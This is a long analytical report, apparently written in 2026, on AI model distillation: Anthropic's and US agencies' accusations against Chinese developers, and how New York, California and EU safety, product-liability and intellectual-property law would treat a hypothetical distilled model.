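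Even so, the September figures weaken the argument that distillation matters little because it yields too little data. Lambert estimated 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times the 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. That rate may not apply to Alibaba's exchanges, but a shortage of data is very unlikely to have limited what Alibaba learned from Claude. How much data Alibaba kept after filtering and how much that data helped are unknown.

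Anthropic states that Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But the 151 million exchanges took place from May to July, and Fudan's article cites usage figures for Qwen 3.6 Plus from early April, so those exchanges can't have contributed to that model as first released. Alibaba may well have collected others earlier, and the US government says it was doing so in late 2025, but the 151 million figure doesn't measure what went into all three models.

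Logs occasionally cover training as well as the collection of outputs. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor its training runs. Such requests are direct evidence that training took place, and they might include the student model's test scores. They wouldn't show how well the student would have done without Claude's answers unless SenseTime also trained a control model.

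Firm A would be in the same position with Model S. It could use its logs to prove that B took a million answers, but not to show whether those answers improved the model by 30 points or 15.

Anthropic's defences offer some indirect evidence. In October, the company said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested it had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes its estimate that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can only count the distillers it detects, so the extraction it measures would also fall if some distillers had become better at hiding.

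If Claude's answers were important to Chinese developers, losing access to them should set those developers back. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5. One unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is some evidence that Z.AI had been relying on the outputs of American models, but it rests on one person's account, and Z.AI released a different model, GLM-5.4, the same week.

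Anthropic has a political and a financial interest in how people read its logs. In the February post, it used them to defend American controls on chip exports, which it supports, arguing that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well the company could defend its lead against Chinese rivals. These interests don't make the logs false, and a company about to answer to public shareholders would take a risk by inventing them. But the public has only Anthropic's summaries, so outsiders have to take its word for which accounts belonged to whom.

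### The American agencies' advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency announced a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese developers. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

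The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the allegations against each company. The agencies say that DeepSeek has targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and xAI's Grok since late 2024, that Moonshot began collecting answers from Claude and GPT in mid-2025, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. If Grok learned partly from OpenAI's models, as Musk's testimony suggests, a company that distilled Grok may also have picked up some of OpenAI's work.

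The agencies' strongest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, is that these campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". No amount of evidence that the companies collected model outputs can support this, because it requires comparing distillation with everything else the companies do, such as pre-training and reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much of China's AI sector depends on the practice.

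The agencies' argument about cost is better supported. DeepSeek became famous for a reported training cost of $5.6 million, and the agencies object that this leaves out the cost of data it acquired through distillation. The reported cost of model S would have the same gap if firm B took A's answers without paying. DeepSeek's correct total would be higher than the published one, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

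The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory may not be independent of the companies' complaints. If the agencies worked from logs that Anthropic and OpenAI gave them, the advisory officially endorses the companies' evidence but adds little to it.

One of their recommendations could make responsibility harder to assign. They suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know. A student model could also learn from the altered answers. If it later gave harmful advice, its developer could claim that the teacher's owner had introduced the error on purpose.

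None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's questions. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and the commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. Chinese officials seem to have been less absolute in private. A US official told Reuters that in July they described distillation to American counterparts as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments.

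Fudan's article, published in May, states the Chinese position more fully. It argues that American companies have spent enormous sums on their models and want the government to protect the investment. It accuses them of a double standard because American universities trained early open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna on material from GPT models, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. These points are more about fairness than about what DeepSeek or Moonshot did.

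Its technical argument is better. DeepSeek is known for designs that make models cheaper to run, such as more efficient forms of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones). A developer can't obtain such a design from a rival's answers. This is a good reply to the agencies' use of the word "core", but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek's models gained in post-training, where a teacher's answers help most.

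### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The most contested case began in July 2026, when the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model when it trained Kimi K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the Treasury secretary, the trade representative and a senior State Department official all spoke of intellectual property theft. Their statements, as Axios reports them, include no logs or test results. The administration was threatening sanctions at the time, so it had a political reason to make the case sound strong.

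Lambert objects that Fable 5 came out too late for K3 to have been trained on its outputs. The short gap between the two releases does make it very unlikely that Fable's outputs shaped K3's pre-training. They could still have made a smaller contribution near the end of training, since fine-tuning needs far less data and MiniMax took only a day to redirect its collection to a new Claude model.

Anthropic's September report supports part of the charge. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and says Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning to train its models. But in the ten-day sample Anthropic describes, the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was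 by Zhipu, which gave up and went back to Opus. So there is good evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers around the time of K3's release, but little public evidence that those answers came from Fable.

Comparing the models' abilities doesn't settle whether Moonshot distilled Fable. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that Moonshot's K3 performed well below other frontier models in cybersecurity, but Fable has extra safeguards in that field, so a company that distilled it might have learned little about cybersecurity. A forensic test like the one by Rawat and colleagues would also be hard to apply, because outside investigators can't see Claude's full reasoning.

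OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more cautious than the officials when asked whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, saying it was too early to tell. OpenAI competes with these models and had already accused DeepSeek of distillation, so it had no obvious reason to hold back.

### ByteDance's reported ban

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is not named in any of these accusations. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, relays a report by The Information that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers to distil competitors' models, even though this meant slower progress. Models from several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused have since overtaken ByteDance's.

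The account of ByteDance's internal ban rests on a press report, and ByteDance benefits if people believe it while the US government is threatening sanctions. But the reported ban predates those threats. ByteDance's absence from both Anthropic's list and the agencies' list is also consistent with the ban, though it doesn't prove that every team obeyed.

ByteDance, a capable Chinese developer, built its models without distilling American ones and fell behind Moonshot and DeepSeek. This is consistent with distillation giving its rivals a real advantage. But ByteDance is not a clean control for the other cases, because it also differs from those companies in its staff, products and methods, and any of these could explain the gap. Nor can one company's record show how large the advantage was.

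## Safety duties: what laws and codes say about distilled models

Laws on advanced AI mostly use a threshold for training computing power to determine which models they regulate. A distilled student can stay under the threshold because its developer benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. New York passed a law with a clause that addressed this directly, but removed the clause three months later.

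### New York's distillation clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. Under the signed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model could count as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, or if its developer produced it by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. An earlier version published by the New York State Senate set no minimum cost for distilled models, so even one made by a hobbyist could have counted.

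The Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition covered training on sampled text but excluded a student as large as its teacher, and arguably a student that matched its teacher only in chemistry. The clause also covered only one generation of distillation, because the teacher had to qualify through its own compute and cost. A model distilled from Model S would therefore not have counted.

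If firm A's teacher was a frontier model, and Model S is smaller but similar in ability, whether Model S was also a frontier model would depend on its cost. The Act counted only the cost of computing for the "final training run", at American cloud prices. If that means the full run that produced the model, as opposed to earlier experiments, it includes firm B's $30m of pre-training, and Model S is well over $5m. If it means only the training on A's answers, the cost is $0.5m and Model S is not a frontier model. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, a note by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the $5m as the cost of the distillation, which supports the narrow reading. The Act's wording, the compute cost "for such model", fits the wide reading better.

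B would have had no duties on either reading. The duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had spent over $100m in total on computing for frontier models, and B had spent $30.5m. It would have needed four models like Model S to pass $100m. A large developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep its test results and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths from a biological weapon.

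This limit matters for the argument over the clause's removal. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reports that the clause was meant to make the law cover companies like DeepSeek. An unnamed source complained of the governor's rewrite, "They just let China off the hook." But at DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6m, a model would have barely passed the $5m floor, and DeepSeek would have needed 18 of them to become a large developer. DeepSeek may have spent far more in total, but New York would have had to prove that.

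The signed text also gave the teacher's owner a duty. A large developer's protocol had to describe how the developer tested whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A would therefore have had to consider dangerous students before releasing the teacher, but would not have had to test students that others made.

### The repeal, and the test that replaced it

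Hochul had signed the act on condition that legislators amend it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), they introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The amendment replaced the whole article, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that this removed the distillation clause. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The December text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so the clause was in force for about a week at most.

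The public reasons for the rewrite concerned the law as a whole, and none was an argument against regulating distilled models. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the governor's objection, in her approval message, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her on the value of a "unified benchmark" with California. Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed the alignment in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) because it reduced "patchwork policy". The clause on distilled models seems to have been dropped because California's law had nothing like it.

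The amended text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a "preceding foundation model". California's law, SB 53, uses nearly identical wording, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

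Model S used about 1.01 × 10^25 operations, roughly a tenth of the threshold, so it falls outside both laws. The teacher's training does not count, however large, because B modified its own base model and not the teacher.

If B had instead downloaded A's frontier model and fine-tuned it, the result would still be a frontier model, because the computing power used in A's original training run counts toward the total. B would probably still not be a frontier developer, because both laws define one as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

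California's legislators acknowledged that their test might miss some risks, writing into the law that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. For now, California only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving such models.

Congress has considered the same approach. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, used the 10^26 test and had no distillation clause. It let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not have used that power to cover a capable student model trained with less compute.

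### Who is the provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this definition. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission follows them in enforcement, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

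If B first supplies Model S to firm C in the EU, B is its provider. A is the provider of the teacher, and selling a million answers does not make it the provider of Model S as well. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. One might expect B's summary to mention its use of A's answers.

Model S also falls into the stricter class of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. B's pre-training used exactly 10^25, and the training on A's answers takes the total just over. B must therefore notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. B can argue that Model S is not among the most advanced models, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model under the threshold on the basis of its capabilities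 or impact.

| | New York, as signed | New York, as amended, and California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Distilled from a frontier model for more than $5m of computing | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Figure for Model S | $30m or $0.5m, depending on the reading | About 1.01 × 10^25 | About 1.01 × 10^25 |
| Is Model S covered? | Uncertain | No | Yes |
| Does B have the main safety duties? | No, it has spent too little in total | No | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption |

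### Why the one-third rule does not fit distillation

C changes Model S before selling it, so C might be a provider too. The European Commission treats a modifier as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Model S, that cutoff is about 3.4 × 10^24 operations. C used 10^22, or 0.3% of the cutoff, so it doesn't become the provider. If C couldn't find out or estimate B's total, it would use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, which is nearly the same cutoff.

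The rule is written for cases where someone changes an existing model's weights. A student trained on sampled text has no original model in that sense. If a regulator nevertheless treated A's teacher, trained with at least 10^26 operations, as the original, B would need more than 3.3 × 10^25 operations to count as a provider. B used less than a third of that, so it would not be responsible under the rule for a model that it pre-trained itself.

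Treating B's base as the original causes a different problem. A separate firm could have bought the base from B and trained it on A's answers. That training used 10^23 operations, only 3% of the rule's threshold, yet it raised the score from 40 to 70. The Commission expects a modification to need a lot of computing before it changes a model significantly, but a good teacher model makes the same change possible with much less. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a 30-point gain is a significant change and treat the firm as a provider, but the firm could not tell this in advance from the amount of computing it used.

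The guidelines treat distillation differently when one company does all the work. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so they count anything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle. A provider that refined its own model with another model's answers would still have one model to account for and one continuing set of duties.

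A regulator might try to fix the compute test by also counting the operations the teacher used to write the answers. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation among the computing that providers must include. B can log that computing when it generates data with its own models, but for A's answers it would need figures that only A has.

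Adding A's operations would make almost no difference to Model S's total. If each answer has 2,000 tokens, the teacher uses 200 billion weights for each token, and each weight takes two operations, then a million answers take 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of B's pre-training. The addition could matter at the scale that Anthropic alleges against Alibaba. By the same arithmetic, 151 million exchanges of 25,000 tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 15% of the EU threshold. Even then, the student's total leaves out the far larger amount of computing used to train the teacher.

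The European Commission says it may change its approach as technology develops. In May 2026, the download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the original July 2025 text.

### When a provider can rely on an earlier model's safety assessment

Providers of systemic-risk models can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show that they meet their legal duties. Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. For example, the company doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators. The company compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, such as help with making biological weapons.

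The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model", which has three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result.
- The company has enough visibility into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
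- There are no other reasonable grounds for thinking that its risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with it and must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about. The new model must score no higher on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would foreseeably make the new model more dangerous.

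A company that distils its own model can often meet these conditions. Google, for example, has the weights and test results of the larger Gemini model from which it distils its smaller ones, and a smaller model will usually score lower. Comparing the safeguards still takes some work, because a distilled model may not refuse the requests that the larger model refuses.

B can't use A's teacher in this way because B has seen only its answers. This is true even if A has completed the full assessment and the teacher outscores Model S on every benchmark. A could fix this by giving B confidential access to the weights, but a company that sells answers in order to keep its weights private is unlikely to agree. If the teacher had open weights, B could inspect them, but it would still need the other information, and the teacher would still have to meet the remaining conditions.

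B has to assess Model S in full, even though it knows everything about its own base and could try using that as the reference model. The base scored 40 and Model S scores 70, so Model S would fail the comparison on any relevant benchmark that showed a similar jump. A full assessment seems right, since nobody has yet examined a model with this combination of abilities and safeguards.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

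Large AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. California and New York now require such a framework from the largest developers, but it only has to cover the developer's own frontier models. The amended New York law also dropped the duty to consider whether a model could help create another.

The companies' frameworks have a similar scope. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers unexpectedly capable distilled models, but only those that OpenAI itself deploys. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also center on each company's own models, and their security measures focus on preventing theft of the weights, which a distiller doesn't need. A company can therefore comply fully with its framework while a rival collects millions of answers from the company's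 model.

It would be unreasonable to expect A to promise that Model S is safe, since A can neither test nor withdraw it. New York's governor accepted a milder version of this point. According to Levi and colleagues, the governor's approval memo noted that developers may describe the limits of their knowledge about incidents involving models that unaffiliated third parties have modified. A knows even less about Model S, which was never its model. But A controls who can buy its model's answers in bulk, and a framework could include a commitment about that.

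### Should duties depend on lineage, the developer or test results?

New York's original clause made a model's lineage a reason to regulate it. The argument for doing so is that a student model can be capable but lack safeguards. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) includes inherited capabilities among the reasons for Congress to act. In its April memorandum, the White House also said that foreign distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models, ASIS International reports.

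However, a model's lineage is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. In the invented figures for Model S, B reaches 70 when trained on A's answers and 72 when trained by trial and error for the same money. A rule based on lineage would cover only the weaker model. It would also be hard to enforce against a developer who hides which teacher model it used, because forensic tests can often be wrong.

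Supporters of a lineage rule can reply that the law could require developers to declare their teacher models, and treat a frontier teacher as a reason to test the student rather than as proof of danger. A developer who makes a false declaration takes a legal risk that one who stays silent does not. This is a sensible use of lineage, but the protection would come from the testing.

EU law instead places the duties on whoever develops the student and puts it on the market. For Model S that is B, which can test the model and delay its release. B may be in a country whose government won't help enforce foreign rules, so the EU controls access to its market. A foreign provider of a systemic-risk model has the same duties as a European one and must appoint a representative in the EU before selling there. If B has clearly excluded the EU and C builds Model S into a product for European customers,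 the European Commission treats C as the provider. These rules should work on companies that want European business. They do little about open weights that people have already downloaded, but A could not recall those either.

The remaining option is to test every model, whatever its lineage or maker. The experiments on subliminal learning support this, because the students had traits that nobody could have spotted by reading the training data. Testing would also catch a dangerous model that had no teacher. But developers release a great many modified models, most of them harmless, and fully assessing each one would cost more than many of them cost to make. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

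A cheap first check can reduce that cost. In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose deciding whether a modified model needs a new provider by combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether the change creates or increases risks. They designed this for modified models, but it would also suit distillation. A compute threshold alone would miss the training on A's answers, which used 1% as many operations as the pre-training, but reviewers scanning for consequences would notice the 30-point gain and ask what Model S can now do.

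The developer would normally carry out such a review and would rather find nothing. A regulator could reduce this problem by fixing a short set of tests in advance and repeating them on a sample of models. That would be much cheaper than a full assessment, but it would miss any danger the tests don't measure.

By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Under the law, it must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Outsiders would struggle to verify a lineage rule. Developers could not easily apply a review of consequences before training, because B could not know how much Model S would gain from A's answers until it had trained the model on them.

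## Liability when a distilled model causes harm or was made without permission

Suppose firm C sells its version of Model S as a health assistant, and a patient who follows its advice on a drug dose ends up in hospital. The patient will want compensation from somebody. If firm B collected the teacher's answers through false accounts, firm A will also want compensation from B. The two claims are largely separate, so B can't defend itself against the patient by showing that it paid A for the answers, and A can sue B even if Model S never hurts anyone.

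### Suing for harm in the United States

The American ruling closest to the patient's case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier developed the language model LaMDA. The court let most of the claims proceed. It was deciding only whether Garcia had stated a valid case, so it assumed her allegations were true.

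One claim was negligence, which requires a duty of care, a careless act and a resulting injury. In Florida, a firm can owe a duty if it creates a foreseeable risk to others that it can control. B and C would probably meet that test, because either could have checked Model S's advice on drug doses before releasing the model. A can foresee that someone who buys a million answers will train a model on them, but it controls only the sale. The patient would therefore have to show that the sale was careless, perhaps because A knew that its medical answers were unreliable.

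If B got the answers by deception, A didn't knowingly make that sale either. The patient could still argue that A guarded its service carelessly, but that is a much weaker case, even though A's public warnings about distillation would help prove that A foresaw the risk.

The patient also has to prove causation, usually by showing that the injury would probably not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. A control model can help. Suppose Model S gives a dangerous answer to this kind of question 6 times in 1,000, and the control that B trained on its own answers does so 4 times. If A's answers only added mistakes, the chance that they caused this one is

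$$\frac{6-4}{6} = \frac{1}{3},$$

which is too low. If the control's rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 5/6 and the patient could succeed. Some American courts reason this way about toxic chemicals, and expect a claimant who relies on statistics to show that exposure more than doubled the risk. A's share would be larger than the formula suggests if its answers cured some mistakes while introducing others. As with benchmark scores, the result also depends on the choice of control.

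Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. It can also apply to a firm that supplied a defective component, or that took a substantial part in building a component into a product and so made the product defective. In *Garcia*, the court allowed the claim against Google to proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the development of Character.AI's app, and had provided computing that the app could not have existed without. The court said Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public.

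On the first version, the court relied on *Levine v. Wyeth*, a 2010 case about generic drug makers that had copied a brand-name drug's label. The brand's owners did not become component suppliers just because others copied their words. A company that distils without permission also copies words, so the comparison favours A. But in 2017, California's Supreme Court held that a brand-name manufacturer could be liable for a deficient warning that a generic manufacturer had copied. American law generally requires generic drugs to carry the brand's label, however, and B has no such duty to imitate A's teacher.

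If A agreed to the distillation, its liability may depend partly on how much it helped B. The court also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge and substantial help, and the court noted that routine services don't count as substantial help. Ordinary API access, offered to every customer on the same terms, looks routine. A would be more exposed if its engineers had chosen the prompts, adapted the teacher and advised B on training.

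A would have another defence because it sold only text. The court treated Character.AI as a product only for Garcia's complaints about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, not for those about its ideas or expression. The patient can criticise the design of C's health assistant, but A's answers are entirely expression.

None of this is settled law. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case after the parties agreed to settle, so it never made a final ruling on the component theory. In another suit over a suicide, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

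### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and doesn't require the injured person to prove carelessness. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification brings them under the new ones. A model released in 2025 could therefore come under the Directive if C substantially changed it in 2027.

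The patient could claim for physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm. Someone who lost their savings by following a model's investment advice could not, because the Directive doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

B is a manufacturer because it developed Model S. C is one too if it sells the model under its own name. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. If they are outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer.

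A would be liable only as the manufacturer of a defective component. The definition of a component is broad, covering any "tangible or intangible" item or raw material integrated into a product, but it may not cover training data. According to the Directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books, which a million written answers closely resemble. The answers are also not part of Model S in the ordinary sense, since B could delete them after training and the model would work exactly as before.

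The patient's lawyer can reply that the preamble requires a component to be a product in its own right when somebody adds it outside the main manufacturer's control, whereas B added these answers itself. The point is arguable, but a court would more likely treat the answers as information.

The case against A is stronger if the student's product sends requests to the teacher while customers are using it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly did this with some of their customers' requests. Under the Directive, a digital service counts as a component of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it.

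The absence of A's permission is not a complete defence. The legal test is whether the component was within the "manufacturer's control", which means the control of the finished product's manufacturer. Here that is B, which controlled its own training whether or not A agreed to it. A would have to argue instead that it never placed its answers on the EU market. The preamble also protects a firm if someone else caused its product to leave the manufacturing process against the firm's will. This fits a stolen prototype better than answers that A's servers sent to a customer who used a false name.

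A has a better defence in most cases. A component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions it received from the product's manufacturer. B wrote the prompts, filtered the answers and decided whether to add any safety training. The defence would fail if the answers contained a hidden flaw that B had not asked for. A provider that deliberately altered its answers to suspected distillers, as the American agencies recommend, would therefore risk liability if someone was later hurt.

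The Directive excuses a defect that the state of scientific knowledge made undiscoverable, unless a member state has removed that defence. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what B actually knew. It would not be enough for B to prove that nobody could have found the flaw by reading the training data, because research on subliminal learning, public since 2025, shows that developers can find inherited traits by testing the student. B would have to prove that no available test would have revealed the flaw.

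C's fine-tuning may count as a substantial modification. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a substantial modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in the initial risk assessment, and must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or raise the risk. Unlike the one-third rule for AI providers, this test doesn't depend on computing power. C's fine-tuning used only 10^22 operations, but it could easily be substantial if it removed Model S's refusals.

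A firm that makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product, becomes a manufacturer itself. It can escape liability if it proves that the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect. This is hard to prove for a neural network after full fine-tuning. If C used LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, it could remove the weights it added and check whether the model still gave the dangerous answer.

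If B had agreed to C's modification, the change would count as within B's control, and B could not avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared later. It's less clear whether publishing open weights under a licence that permits modification counts as agreeing to every later change.

Distillation leaves the teacher model unchanged, but it may substantially modify the student's base model if one firm puts that base model on the market and another then trains it on the teacher's answers.

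The patient wouldn't have to reconstruct Model S's lineage. Once the patient has a plausible case, a court can order B to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product is defective if B refuses. Disclosure is a much better way to find out how Model S was trained than a forensic test with a high error rate. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only needs to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm.

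### What the teacher's owner can claim

Lee's *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* examines whether distillation could be copyright infringement, trade-secret misappropriation or breach of contract. According to the abstract, the legal stakes depend on how the distiller gained access to the teacher and what limits applied to that access. If the distiller took only the teacher's outputs, the teacher's owner usually has its best claim in contract.

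Copyright gives A a weak claim against B. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and A's engineers built the teacher but did not write its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in the outputs to their customers. Even where somebody owns copyright in an answer, it protects the wording but not the method of solving the problem, and B mostly wants the method.

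The result is different when people wrote the training material. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a Delaware court rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had used legal summaries written by Westlaw's human editors to build a competing research tool.

Trade-secret law can protect valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A's weights qualify, but B never obtained them, and the answers A sends to customers are not secret. Under American law, it is also not improper to discover a secret by reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully acquired product to learn how it works. Training on answers from a genuine account closely resembles reverse engineering.

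False accounts strengthen A's claim, because the same law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) also gives A some support. In that case, a federal appeals court held that anyone could look up a single quote in an insurance database, but that using a robot to collect a vast number of them might still misappropriate the database as a whole. A would have to identify an equivalent secret, and the teacher's hidden reasoning is a good candidate because A withholds it from customers.

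A then has to connect the secret to the defendant. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets through former xAI employees, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly acquired or used confidential information. That case didn't involve distillation, but A would face the same requirement, and A's account logs might satisfy it.

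If B accepted terms that forbid training a competing model, A can sue for breach of contract, even if the answers are neither secret nor original. But those terms bind only the people who agreed to them and the companies they acted for. C never agreed to A's terms, and neither did a developer who found a dataset of the teacher's answers online. A company that buys conversation records from a data vendor may not have agreed either, even if the original customer did.

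The compensation may also be less than A hopes for, because contract damages normally cover the claimant's loss, not the other side's gain. If A would have sold the answers for $1.5m, that price is a natural starting point, even if the answers were worth far more to B. B could also argue that copyright law overrides a contract term that restricts copying of material nobody owns. A California court accepted a similar argument in 2024, when X, formerly Twitter, sued the data-collection company Bright Data for gathering public posts.

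### Licences that follow the outputs

Some developers who publish open weights have tried to extend their licences to models trained on their models' outputs. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use a model freely except for listed harmful purposes. The 2022 version for the image generator Stable Diffusion counts another model as a derivative if its developer made it perform similarly to Stable Diffusion through "the generation of synthetic data by the Model for training the other model". Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models define derivatives in nearly the same way.

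| Licence | Student trained on the outputs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (2022) | A derivative, if trained to perform similarly | Pass on the use restrictions |
| Gemma terms, up to Gemma 3 | A derivative, if trained to perform similarly | Pass on Google's use restrictions |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Forbidden, unless the student is itself a Llama 3 model or a derivative of one | Not applicable |
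| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) and Llama 4 (2025) | Allowed | Begin the student's name with "Llama" if distributing it |
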